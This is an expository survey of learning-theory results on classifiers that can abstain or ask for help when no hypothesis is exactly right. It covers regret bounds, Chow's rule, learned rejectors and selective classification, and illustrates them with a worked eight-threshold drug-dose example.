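# Learning with abstention and requests for help: which guarantees survive when no hypothesis is exactly right

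## Why low regret can be too weak, and what a learner can do instead

Classification is the task of labeling an input, such as deciding from test results whether a patient has a certain disease, or whether a payment is fraudulent. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, a learning algorithm (the learner) works from labeled examples and a hypothesis class, a set of prediction rules that each give a label to every possible input. In most of the theory, the learner must answer every time. In a smaller literature, it can abstain, which means declining to predict on an input (usually written ⊥ or "?"), or send a query, which is a request for the correct label or for advice on what to do. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares such a learner to a general practitioner who meets unusual symptoms. The doctor can act on a diagnosis that may be wrong, occasionally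 with catastrophic results, or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. The hard case is when every rule in the hypothesis class is wrong on some inputs.

### When one of the hypotheses is right

In each of T rounds of online learning, the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the true label. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied this setting and bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes. No bound is possible without some restriction, because an adversary who picks each label after seeing the prediction can make every prediction wrong. The classical restriction is realizability, which means that some hypothesis in the class gives the correct label for every input. The learner can then keep a version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label seen so far.

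For example, suppose the inputs are 1 to 8 and the hypotheses are nine thresholds, h_1 to h_9, where h_k answers 1 when x ≥ k and 0 otherwise. Suppose for now that one of the nine is correct. A learner that follows an arbitrary member of the version space can make eight mistakes, since each mistake may remove only one hypothesis. The halving algorithm instead takes a majority vote over the version space, so each mistake removes at least half of it. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) uses this to derive a limit of log₂ N mistakes for N hypotheses. On input 4, five of the nine thresholds answer 0. If that majority is wrong, h_1 to h_4 remain. Input 2 splits them evenly, and one further input splits whichever pair is left. An adversary can therefore force three mistakes, but no more, since log₂ 9 is about 3.2.

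The Littlestone dimension of this class is also three. This is the most mistakes an adversary can force an optimal deterministic learner to make in the realizable case. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give the dimension of any chain of c thresholds as log₂ c, rounded down.

When inputs are instead independent random draws from one fixed distribution, learnability depends on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single input can receive either label but no threshold gives 1 to a smaller input and 0 to a larger one. A class is learnable from random data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and against an adversary exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. *Agnostic Online Learning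 with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) illustrates the gap with thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

With random inputs and a correct threshold somewhere in the class, 74 labelled examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any threshold consistent with them will err on at most 5% of future inputs. Against an adversary, no number of examples is enough, which Sutherland and Hu prove by bisection. The adversary presents the midpoint between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1, waits for the prediction, and declares the opposite label. The learner errs in every round, even though some threshold still fits all the labels, however long this goes on.

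### When none of them is

*Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) drops the assumption of a correct hypothesis. It uses "agnostic" to describe learning with virtually no assumptions about the rule behind the labels. Because the learner may then be unable to get close to the truth, the paper introduces a benchmark, the "touchstone" class, and compares the learner with the best function in it. With high probability, the learner's expected loss must exceed that function's by no more than a small ε. The paper also notes that when the truth is too complex for the class, even the best approximation may have significant error.

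In the eight-point example, let the true label now be 1 only on the inputs 4, 5 and 6, with all eight inputs equally likely. One can think of the inputs as doses of a drug and of the label 1 as "safe and effective". The thresholds then express the belief that any dose above some minimum will do, and the truth is that the two highest doses are toxic. Every threshold is wrong somewhere:

| Hypothesis | Inputs it gets wrong | Error rate |
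|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 62.5% |
| h_2 | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 50% |
| h_3 | 3, 7, 8 | 37.5% |
| h_4 | 7, 8 | 25% |
| h_5 | 4, 7, 8 | 37.5% |
| h_6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 50% |
| h_7 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 62.5% |
| h_8 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 50% |
| h_9 | 4, 5, 6 | 37.5% |

The best threshold is h_4, which is wrong on inputs 7 and 8 and has an error rate of 25%. The halving algorithm cannot find it. A label of 0 on input 7 removes h_1 to h_7 from the version space, including h_4, and a label of 1 on input 4, 5 or 6 then removes h_8 and h_9, which leaves the version space empty. Blum (2025), in *Online learning*, considers the crudest fix, which is to restart with the full class whenever this happens. The learner then makes at most log₂ N × (OPT + 1) mistakes, where OPT is the number that the best hypothesis makes. For nine thresholds and a thousand rounds in which h_4 errs 250 times, this bound is almost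 800, compared with about 500 expected mistakes from tossing a coin.

A richer class is the other obvious remedy. The truth here is an interval, and intervals have VC dimension 2; by the exact formula of Daga and Ramu, intervals on eight points have Littlestone dimension 4, so the larger class costs only one extra mistake in the worst case. But someone has to know beforehand that the truth is an interval. The only class certain to contain the truth, whatever it is, consists of all 256 ways to label the eight points. Its Littlestone dimension is 8, and within it the labels of seven inputs carry no information about the eighth. (A learner could of course memorise eight labels. The example stands for problems with far too many inputs for that, where the thresholds are all the learner has to generalise with.)

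### What regret measures

When labels can be arbitrary, there is no finite bound on the number of mistakes. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, instead bounds the regret, which is the learner's total loss, here its number of mistakes, minus that of the best fixed hypothesis on the same sequence. Even this requires that the environment choose each label without knowing the learner's prediction, and that the learner be free to randomise. Otherwise an adversary can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time.

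Under these conditions a weighted vote does well. Every hypothesis starts with weight 1, and the learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on hypotheses that answer 1. After each round it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that erred by e^(−η), with η = √(8 ln N / T). For nine thresholds and a thousand rounds, each error reduces a hypothesis's weight by about 12%, so a single error doesn't rule it out, but a hypothesis that keeps erring more often than the best one soon has hardly any influence. The expected regret is at most √(½ T ln N), which is about 33 mistakes in a thousand rounds and about 1,050 in a million. Per round, this bound falls from 3.3% to 0.1%, and it tends to zero as T grows, so such algorithms are called "no-regret". For infinite classes the Littlestone dimension replaces ln N, up to a factor logarithmic in T, and Ben-David and colleagues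 prove that no learner can push the worst-case regret below the order of √(Littlestone dimension × T).

A learner with low regret can still make many errors. Over a million random rounds, h_4 errs about 250,000 times, and the bound allows the learner about 251,000 errors. The learner's regret per round is then close to zero, but it is still wrong one time in four, mostly on inputs 7 and 8, where it approves a toxic dose. Such a guarantee may be enough for a spam filter, but it is not acceptable where a single error is irreparable.

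Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent with sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret goes to zero, may still make arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), nearly all theoretical work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. This assumption allows an algorithm to try every possible behaviour and see what works. In bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward, it is enough to assume that rewards are bounded, because this limits the loss from any one bad choice.

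Some definitions of regret rely on a less obvious version of the same assumption: they compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". Under these definitions, an agent that has entered Hell, where all actions are equally bad, counts as optimal from then on.

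### Why something must be paid

No algorithm can remove this difficulty. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the label in each round, and the learner sees the label only after answering. Any answer is wrong with probability one half, so a learner that always answers makes T/2 errors on average over T rounds. Ben-David and colleagues use labels of this kind to prove their lower bound on regret. Yet the regret here is small. If the same input appears a thousand times, the learner makes about 500 errors and the better of the two constant rules, chosen in hindsight, makes about 487, so the regret is about 13.

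A learner that can abstain and answers in A of the T rounds makes A/2 errors on average, so each abstention reduces the expected number of errors by one half. To keep that number down to one in a thousand rounds, the learner can answer only twice.

Pure noise is an extreme case, but a learner does no better on a new input if its hypotheses have no bearing on that input. Suppose we toss the coin once for each of the eight inputs and keep the results fixed. The first time the learner sees each input, it can guess, making half an error on average, or abstain. Over all eight inputs, that means four errors on average if it always guesses, or eight abstentions if it always abstains. After that, it can answer from memory. Balsubramani explains the trade-off more generally. A classifier abstains on inputs where it is unsure, and it would err comparatively often on those inputs if it had to answer.

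When the positive inputs are 4, 5 and 6, a learner can avoid errors with much less abstention than when the labels are coin flips. If it answers with h_4 and abstains on 7 and 8, it makes no errors, and its coverage, the fraction of inputs on which it predicts, is 75%. But it has to find out where h_4 is wrong, and the class of thresholds does not contain that information.

### Four questions for each proposal

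Guarantees for learners that abstain or ask can look alike and mean quite different things. Four questions help to tell them apart.

The inputs may be random draws from a fixed distribution, the choices of an adversary, or a mixture of the two. In the mixed model that Montasser studies, each input is either drawn from an unknown distribution or inserted by an adversary, and the learner never finds out which.

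A learner may be held to an absolute standard, such as being accurate every time it answers, or compared with a mentor, a supervisor with a fixed policy who shows, when asked, what to do on the current input. Most often it is compared with the best hypothesis in the class, and its regret then depends on which rounds count. Over a thousand rounds, the learner that abstains on 7 and 8 makes no errors and the best threshold makes 250, so the learner's regret is −250. Montasser also considers a stricter benchmark, the errors of the best hypothesis on only those rounds in which the learner answered. On those rounds h_4 makes no errors either, so the regret is 0.

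A measure of performance has to account for abstentions as well as errors, because a learner that always abstains never errs and would do just as well by either of those benchmarks. Some models penalize each abstention, and others limit the number. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner, for example, must be accurate whenever it predicts and may abstain only a bounded number of times. Montasser counts abstentions on the random inputs but not on those the adversary inserts. When the learner queries a person, the penalty is for using that person's time.

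Learning protocols differ in when the learner sees the true label. In ordinary online learning, it sees the label after every round. In the KWIK protocol, as Balsubramani describes it, the learner sees the label only when it abstains, so each abstention gives it information. Montasser also treats the opposite case, a "censored" variant in which the learner sees the label only when it answers. A doctor who refers a patient may be in either position, depending on whether the specialist reports back. The protocol determines whether a cautious learner can discover that h_4 is wrong on input 7. Under KWIK, a single abstention on 7 reveals the error, but in the censored variant, a learner that always abstains on 7 never sees the label.

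## Paying a fixed price for each abstention

The oldest way to weigh abstentions against errors is to assign a fixed penalty of 1 to each error and some smaller penalty c to each abstention. A correct answer has no penalty, and the learner tries to keep its total penalty low. The engineer C. K. Chow began to study this trade-off in 1957, and the rule that minimises the expected penalty is now called Chow's rule.

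### Chow's rule

Suppose the learner knows how likely each label is on every input, and let p be the probability of the more likely label on the current one. Answering with that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, and abstaining has a fixed loss of c, so the learner should abstain when p < 1 − c. Abstaining is only worthwhile if c is below 1/2, because guessing by coin toss has an expected loss of only 1/2.

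For example, suppose c is 0.2 and there are three equally common inputs, on which the label 1 has probability 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55. A learner that always answers 1 has an expected loss of (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.45)/3, or about 0.267 per input. Chow's rule abstains whenever the more likely label has probability below 1 − c = 0.8, so it answers only on the first input. This reduces the expected loss to (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.15 and coverage to one third.

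*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also gives a general relation between the two rates, so the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. In the example, as c rises from zero, the rule at first abstains on every input. It starts to answer on the first input when c passes 0.05, on the second at 0.30 and on the third at 0.45. Each time, the error rate grows by the current c times the share of inputs newly answered, and the three increases again add up to 0.267.

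In practice, a price for abstaining can be hard to set, for instance when errors cause deaths and abstentions cost money. One can instead fix the error rate on answered inputs and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise that error rate, as in selective classification. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as the fixed-price problem. An optimal classifier answers with the best label where the expected loss is below some threshold, abstains where it is above, and if necessary randomises on the boundary.

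All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. In the eight-point example every input has a fixed label, so p is 1 everywhere, and a learner given these probabilities would never abstain and never err. But the learner in that example can use only thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimated with errors.

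### Learning a predictor and a rejector together

A common shortcut is to train a predictor that outputs a score and to abstain when the score is close to the decision boundary. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) shows how this can fail when the predictor comes from a limited class, because the best predictor in the class may be least accurate far from its boundary.

In the eight-point example, the best threshold, h_4, has its boundary between 3 and 4, so a learner that trusts distance from the boundary abstains first on 3 and 4, which h_4 gets right. h_4 gets the toxic doses, 7 and 8, wrong, but they are the farthest inputs above the boundary, and the learner would have to abstain on 1 to 6 as well to abstain on 7. With c = 0.2, the combination of a threshold and an abstention zone centred on it with the lowest average loss answers only on inputs 1 to 3, for a loss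 of 0.125 per input. If the learner can choose the abstention region separately, it can answer with h_4 and abstain from 7 upwards, which reduces the loss to 0.05 per input.

Cortes and colleagues therefore learn a pair (h, r), in which h predicts and the rejector r decides where to abstain, each from its own class. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over m random examples, the true expected cost of every pair is at most

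average cost on the examples + Rad(H) + (1 + c) Rad(R) + √(log(1/δ) / 2m).

Rad(H) and Rad(R) are the Rademacher complexities of the two classes, which measure how well their members can fit random labels on m inputs. For simple classes, they shrink in proportion to 1/√m. The bound holds even if no pair is correct, so a learner that minimises the average loss on its examples will still come close to the best pair.

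Finding that pair is computationally hard for most classes, so the practical algorithms minimise a convex surrogate for the true loss, which gives weaker guarantees. The excess true loss is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate loss, or about 8 times when c is 0.4. However, both excesses are measured against the best of all possible functions, which a limited class may not contain. The result that accounts for the class covers only the realizable case, where some pair never abstains and never errs.

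### When an abstention hides the label

In the online version, labels are arbitrary and the learner must do well from the first round. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) give the learner K pairs, each made up of a predictor and a rejector. In each round the learner picks one pair, possibly at random, and follows it. Its regret is its expected total cost minus that of the best fixed pair, so the benchmark can abstain too.

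The learner sees the true label only when it answers, and it can then work out the loss of every pair. When it abstains, it knows only that the abstaining pairs have loss c. The algorithm, EXP3-ABS, corrects for the missing losses by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. This gives more weight to losses that are rarely observed and makes the estimates right on average. The regret is at most √(2(c² + 1) T log K), where log is the natural logarithm here and below.

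Even when the data are random, missing labels can mislead a learner that averages what it has seen. Suppose it follows the pair that abstains on 7 and 8. It then sees labels only for inputs 1 to 6, where h_4 is right, so it estimates the error rate of the pair "always answer with h_4" as zero instead of 25%. Cortes and colleagues identify this bias as an obstacle to using standard bandit algorithms here, and design a new algorithm that avoids it.

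Later work replaces abstention with deferral, where the system passes the input to a person or another model that may itself be wrong. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study the case where the available experts change from round to round and the learner sees only whether the answer it chose was correct. They prove regret of order T^(2/3), or √T under a further condition on the learner's scores. An adversary may choose the inputs, but the labels must follow a fixed conditional distribution. The proof also assumes that a single hypothesis attains the lowest stand-in loss possible within the class on every input, which comes close to assuming a correct hypothesis. The thresholds fail the same condition when it is applied to errors, since h_4 is wrong on input 7, where h_8 is right, and h_8 is wrong on input 4.

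A deferring system must also consult its experts a minimum number of times. For a model that reports its own confidence, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves that any uniformly efficient learner must collect on the order of log T expert labels at each confidence level where the best policy would accept the model's answer. With fewer labels, the learner could not rule out the possibility that deferring at that level is better.

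### How abstention removes the dependence on T

When the label is visible in every round, a priced abstention achieves much more. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, compare the learner with the best of N hypotheses, none of which can abstain. The labels are arbitrary. For c below 1/2, they prove that the expected regret is at most

log N / (2(1 − 2c)),

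which does not depend on the number of rounds. Without abstention, the best possible order is √(T log N).

For N = 1,000 hypotheses, T = 1,000,000 rounds and c = 0.4, the bounds without their constants are log N / (1 − 2c) ≈ 35 and √(T log N) ≈ 2,600. With the proven constants, they are about 17 and 1,860.

The algorithm is the weighted vote of the previous section, where each error multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−η), except that it never gives the less popular label. If p* is the share of the total weight behind the more popular label, the algorithm abstains with probability 2(1 − p*) and otherwise gives that label. The probability of abstaining therefore falls from 1 when the weight is evenly split to 0 when the hypotheses are unanimous.

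To see what this gains, let r be the share of weight on hypotheses that turn out to be wrong in the current round. The ordinary vote has an expected cost of r. A short calculation shows that the new algorithm's expected cost is

r − (1 − 2c) × min(r, 1 − r).

The saving is greatest when the vote is close, which is also when the ordinary vote is little better than a coin toss.

The proof compares this cost with the mix loss, which is the drop in the logarithm of the total weight in a round, divided by η. The total weight starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best hypothesis, which is e^(−ηL) if that hypothesis makes L errors. The mix losses over all rounds therefore add up to at most L + (log N)/η, whatever the labels are.

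The loss of an ordinary vote can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 in each round. Over T rounds the excess can reach ηT/8, so η has to be small when T is large, which makes log N / η large. This tradeoff produces the √T in the regret bound. Abstaining reduces the loss enough to cancel the excess as long as η is at most 2(1 − 2c). The learner can then keep η at that value for any T, and the regret bound is just log N / η.

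For example, suppose c is 0.4, so η is also 0.4, and in one round 70% of the weight is behind the label 1. The algorithm then abstains with probability 0.6 and otherwise answers 1.

| True label | Cost of ordinary vote | Cost with abstention | Mix loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In both cases the ordinary vote costs more than the mix loss and the vote with abstention costs less.

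The saving disappears as c approaches 1/2. For the same million rounds, the bound rises from 17 at c = 0.4 to 173 at 0.49 and about 1,730 at 0.499, after which the ordinary √T bound applies. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no algorithm can improve on this order when c is between 1/4 and 1/2. The learner must also randomise, because an adversary can contradict every answer a deterministic learner gives and use the abstention rounds to help whichever constant rule does better. This forces a regret of at least cT/2, which is 200,000 for a million rounds at c = 0.4.

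For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension again replaces log N, with an extra factor that grows like log T. Thresholds on the whole interval from 0 to 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they remain unlearnable against an adversary even if the learner can abstain for a fixed penalty.

### The same effect with random data

The online result followed a similar discovery for random data. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, consider a class of VC dimension d and n independent random examples, again without assuming a correct hypothesis. A learner that must always answer can, in general, guarantee only that its error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most the order of √(d/n). If it can abstain at price c, its expected cost exceeds the same error rate by at most the order of

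(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (n(1/2 − c)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. A hundred times as much data reduces the first bound tenfold and the second almost a hundredfold.

The slow rate comes from hypotheses that do about equally well on the examples but disagree on many inputs, because the learner cannot tell from the data which is better. The algorithm uses half of the examples to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors and all others with nearly as few. It then pairs the best hypothesis with each of the others, answering where the two agree and abstaining where they differ. It uses the other half of the examples to choose the pair with the lowest total loss from errors and abstentions.

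The learner can sometimes fill in its abstentions afterwards. If any two hypotheses disagree on at most D inputs, and one label is clearly more likely than the other on every input, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy use fresh examples to replace each abstention with the majority label seen on that input. The excess error then still falls roughly as 1/n. This works for the eight-point example, where D is 8. But D is infinite for many natural classes, and then the excess error of a learner that always answers cannot in general fall faster than order 1/√n, even if every input has a fixed label.

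### What remains when no threshold is right

With nine thresholds and c = 0.4, the bound of Neu and Zhivotovskiy on the regret is about 5.5. For the million random rounds in which h_4 errs about 250,000 times, the guarantee is therefore

errors + 0.4 × abstentions ≤ 250,005.5

in expectation. Without abstention the bound was about 251,050. The excess over the best hypothesis has almost vanished, but the errors of that hypothesis are still there in full.

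The algorithm itself has this weakness, not just the proof. It abstains when the weighted hypotheses disagree, and they soon stop disagreeing. After 200 random rounds, each of the runners-up, h_3, h_5 and h_9, typically has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of h_4. After that, the learner almost never abstains, and it approves the toxic doses nearly every time. The random-data algorithm does the same once it has enough examples to single out h_4. Both algorithms use abstention to find the best hypothesis, and nothing in their design makes them abstain where that hypothesis is wrong.

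A benchmark that can itself abstain gives a better guarantee here. Suppose the learner of Cortes and colleagues has 81 pairs, each combining one of the nine thresholds with a rejector, a rule of the form "abstain from input k upwards", where k runs from 1 to 9 and k = 9 means never. The pair that answers with h_4 and abstains from 7 upwards has a total loss of 0.4 × 250,000 = 100,000. The regret bound is about 3,200, hundreds of times that of Neu and Zhivotovskiy, yet the learner's total loss is at most 103,200 instead of 250,005.5. This works because the list of pairs includes a suitable rejector. If the toxic doses had been 2 and 5, no rejector on the list could have abstained on just those two. Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether their fast rate can be combined with hypotheses that abstain.

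The errors of the best hypothesis also remain in the guarantee of Montasser, even though abstaining on inserted inputs is free there.

### Why a very high price for errors is not enough

A very large penalty for errors does not guarantee that the learner stops making them. If an error is penalized 1,000 times as heavily as an abstention, c is 0.001. Under Chow's rule, with known probabilities, the learner then answers only where it is at least 99.9% sure, so it may still err up to 1,000 times in a million answers. The rule excludes errors altogether only at c = 0, where abstaining on every input is already optimal.

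Making errors count far more than abstentions helps even less when the learner does not know the probabilities. The bound of Neu and Zhivotovskiy counts the best hypothesis's errors as heavily as the learner's own. For the nine thresholds and c = 0.001, it guarantees that the learner's errors plus 0.001 times its abstentions come to at most about 250,001. Always abstaining would give a total of 1,000, about 250 times smaller.

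The algorithm also reacts in the wrong direction. Its probability of abstaining depends only on how the weight is divided, and the price enters only through η = 2(1 − 2c), which grows as abstention becomes cheaper. At c = 0.4 an error removes a third of a hypothesis's weight, but at c = 0.001 it removes 86%. The learner settles on h_4 sooner and so abstains less on inputs 7 and 8. (The authors show that their bound is tight only when c is not too close to zero, so other algorithms may do better at such prices.)

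Allowing the benchmark to abstain solves part of the problem. With the 81 pairs and c = 0.001, the best pair has a total loss of only 250, but the regret bound of Cortes and colleagues is still about 2,960, so the learner may make about 3,200 errors in a million rounds. Lowering c further hardly changes the regret term. In their setting the learner sees a label only when it answers, so it must risk errors to learn which pair is good.

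Letting the penalty for an error go to infinity leads to the KWIK requirement that every answer be accurate, which no finite penalty imposes. Balsubramani notes that the strict form of this requirement does not make sense without a correct hypothesis and has to be relaxed.

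## Answering only where the good hypotheses agree

A learner can require that no answer be wrong and then try to answer as often as possible, instead of setting a penalty for errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this for random data. The learner receives m labelled examples and outputs a pair (f, g), in which the hypothesis f predicts and the selector g decides which inputs to answer. They judge the pair by its coverage and its risk, which here is the error rate on the answered inputs. The learner derives g from the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, whereas the rejectors of the previous section came from a class fixed in advance.

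### Perfect answers from a correct hypothesis

If some hypothesis is correct, it always stays in the version space, so a learner that answers only where the whole version space agrees is never wrong. Suppose for now that h_4 is correct, and that the learner has seen the label 0 on input 2 and the label 1 on input 6. The remaining thresholds, h_3 to h_6, agree on 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, so the learner answers there and abstains on 3, 4 and 5. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two remaining thresholds differ, here 3, 4 and 5. Coverage is one minus the probability of this region.

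The idea goes back to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988). They wanted a teacher to be able to break a complicated rule, such as who counts as a dependent for US income tax, into simple subconcepts and teach one per lesson. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so the learner has to detect when its answer on an earlier subconcept is uncertain. It therefore keeps every formula that fits the examples, and uses a new example only if all the formulas for each earlier subconcept agree on it. They call a learner reliable if its answers are never wrong. To rule out a learner that always abstains, they also require it to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Later authors call this "reliable and probably useful" (RPU) learning, and El-Yaniv and Wiener call the version without errors perfect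 learning.

No learner that is guaranteed to make no errors can have higher coverage. To answer on input 4 in the example, it would have to choose between the labels that h_4 and h_5 give. Both hypotheses fit everything seen so far, so either could be true, and the answer would be wrong in one of the two cases.

### How often such a learner can answer

For N hypotheses on n possible inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a fraction

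((ln 2) × min(N, n) + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new inputs. With nine thresholds and eight equally likely inputs, 69 examples are enough for full coverage with 95% confidence. (If h_4 is correct, 28 are enough, because the learner only has to see inputs 3 and 4.) The proof considers every set of hypotheses whose disagreement region has probability above ε. The chance that all m examples miss that region, and so leave the set intact, is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^N such sets, and adding up their chances gives the bound.

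A learner that answers only where all consistent hypotheses agree needs a number of examples proportional to N, the number of hypotheses, whereas one that always answers with a consistent hypothesis needs only about log N. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this gap can be unavoidable, using an example in which each hypothesis labels a single input 1. A learner that always answers 0 would err on only one input, but a learner that must be certain has to abstain on every input it has not yet seen, because any of them could be the one labelled 1.

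The star number s measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of inputs on which some hypothesis can have any one label flipped, with the others unchanged, by switching to another hypothesis in the class. For thresholds it is 2, since h_3 and h_5 flip the labels that h_4 gives to 3 and 4. For the single-exception class, it is about as large as the number of inputs. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) shows that a sample size of order (s + ln(1/δ))/ξ is enough for a reliable learner that abstains on at most a fraction ξ of inputs. Its algorithm repeats the construction on many samples so that it can tolerate a few with wrong labels. If a sample's version space is empty, the sample must contain wrong labels.

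A finite VC dimension does not guarantee any coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each label. A straight line can separate the arcs, and the hypothesis class contains every straight line. After any finite number of examples, the consistent lines agree only inside the two polygons whose corners are the examples on each arc. These polygons touch the arcs only at their corners, so the learner abstains on almost every new input.

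A simple input distribution helps, but a reliable learner can still need many examples to abstain rarely. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, by Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, considers linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. To abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a reliable learner needs a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^((d+1)/2). In ten dimensions, halving the abstention rate takes about 45 times as many examples, while a learner that always answers can halve its error rate with twice as many.

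Axis-aligned rectangles are another simple class with this problem. If every label so far is 0, the true rectangle could be a tiny one around any unseen input, so the learner must abstain on all of them. According to Hopkins and colleagues, Kivinen proved an exponential lower bound on the number of examples needed for RPU learning of rectangles, even with uniformly distributed inputs, and most researchers had abandoned RPU learning by the early 1990s.

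### Keeping every hypothesis that might be the best

Without a correct hypothesis, the version space may soon be empty. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) replaced it with a larger set, and *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) developed the analysis. Their low-error selective strategy (LESS) finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training examples and keeps it, along with every other hypothesis whose training error rate is within a margin of the lowest. It answers only where all of these hypotheses agree.

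The margin must be wide enough to keep f*, the hypothesis with the lowest true error rate. For a class of VC dimension d, a standard result gives a number σ such that, with high probability, the relevant training and true error rates differ by at most σ. The training error of f* is then at most its true error plus σ. Its true error is no higher than that of the hypothesis with the lowest training error, which in turn is at most that lowest training error plus σ. So f* is within 2σ of the best training error, and LESS uses this as its margin:

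2σ = 4 √((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m).

Since f* is among the hypotheses kept, a learner that answers only when they all agree gives the same answer as f*. Wiener and El-Yaniv call such a learner pointwise-competitive. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, it never errs on an input that f* gets right, whereas a learner that only has low regret may.

### More data, more errors

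In the eight-point example with labels 1 on 4, 5 and 6, f* is h_4, and h_3, h_5 and h_9 each make one more error than h_4. With a margin of one eighth, the learner keeps these four hypotheses. They agree only on 1 and 2, so it abstains on the other six inputs. With a smaller margin, it keeps only h_4, answers everywhere and is wrong on 7 and 8.

The margin shrinks as the number of examples grows. The following table uses δ = 0.05 and, for simplicity, the true error rates instead of the training error rates.

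| Number of examples | Hypotheses kept | Inputs answered | Inputs answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 2,800 | all nine | none | none |
| 2,800 to 6,700 | all except h_1 and h_7 | 1 | none |
| 6,700 to 30,000 | h_3, h_4, h_5, h_9 | 1, 2 | none |
| above 30,000 | h_4 | 1 to 8 | 7, 8 |

The large numbers come mostly from the general-purpose formula for σ. Wiener and El-Yaniv note that other bounds would also work, and one designed for a class of nine hypotheses reduces 30,000 to about 750. With either bound, the learner makes no errors until it identifies the best threshold, and then it starts approving toxic doses. Without a correct hypothesis, its guarantee of never being wrong weakens to a guarantee of never being wrong where the best hypothesis is right.

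Fixing the margin at one eighth forever would prevent this in the example, but only because h_9, which rejects every dose, happens to make nearly as few errors as h_4. Suppose instead that only dose 8 is toxic. Then h_4 makes one error in eight and h_9 makes four, so a margin of one eighth keeps only h_3, h_4 and h_5. All three approve dose 8, so the learner does too. A fixed margin therefore protects least against rare exceptions, which are also the hardest to notice.

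Random labels show the same pattern. If a coin toss decides the label of input 3 each time, h_3 and h_4 have equal error rates, and the learner abstains on 3 however much data it has. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* that this is unavoidable, because no learner can tell whether such hypotheses are exactly tied or one is slightly better. But if coin tosses decide the labels of 7 and 8 instead, h_4 is still the single best threshold. With enough data, the learner answers 1 on both inputs and is wrong on them half the time.

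### What determines coverage

Wiener and El-Yaniv bound how often LESS abstains by bounding the size of the remaining hypotheses' disagreement region, using Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ. For each r, the hypotheses that differ from f* on at most a fraction r of inputs have a disagreement region, and the probability of that region is divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r above some minimum. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes θ as a measure of how much of the input space is still ambiguous among nearly correct hypotheses.

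For thresholds, θ is 2. Only h_3 and h_5, among the other thresholds, differ from h_4 on at most one input in eight, and together they make two inputs ambiguous. If each hypothesis in a class has its own separate exceptions, θ can be very large, because many hypotheses that are each close to f* can together disagree almost everywhere. For linear classifiers through the centre of a sphere with uniformly distributed inputs, θ is at most √d. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ for decision trees.

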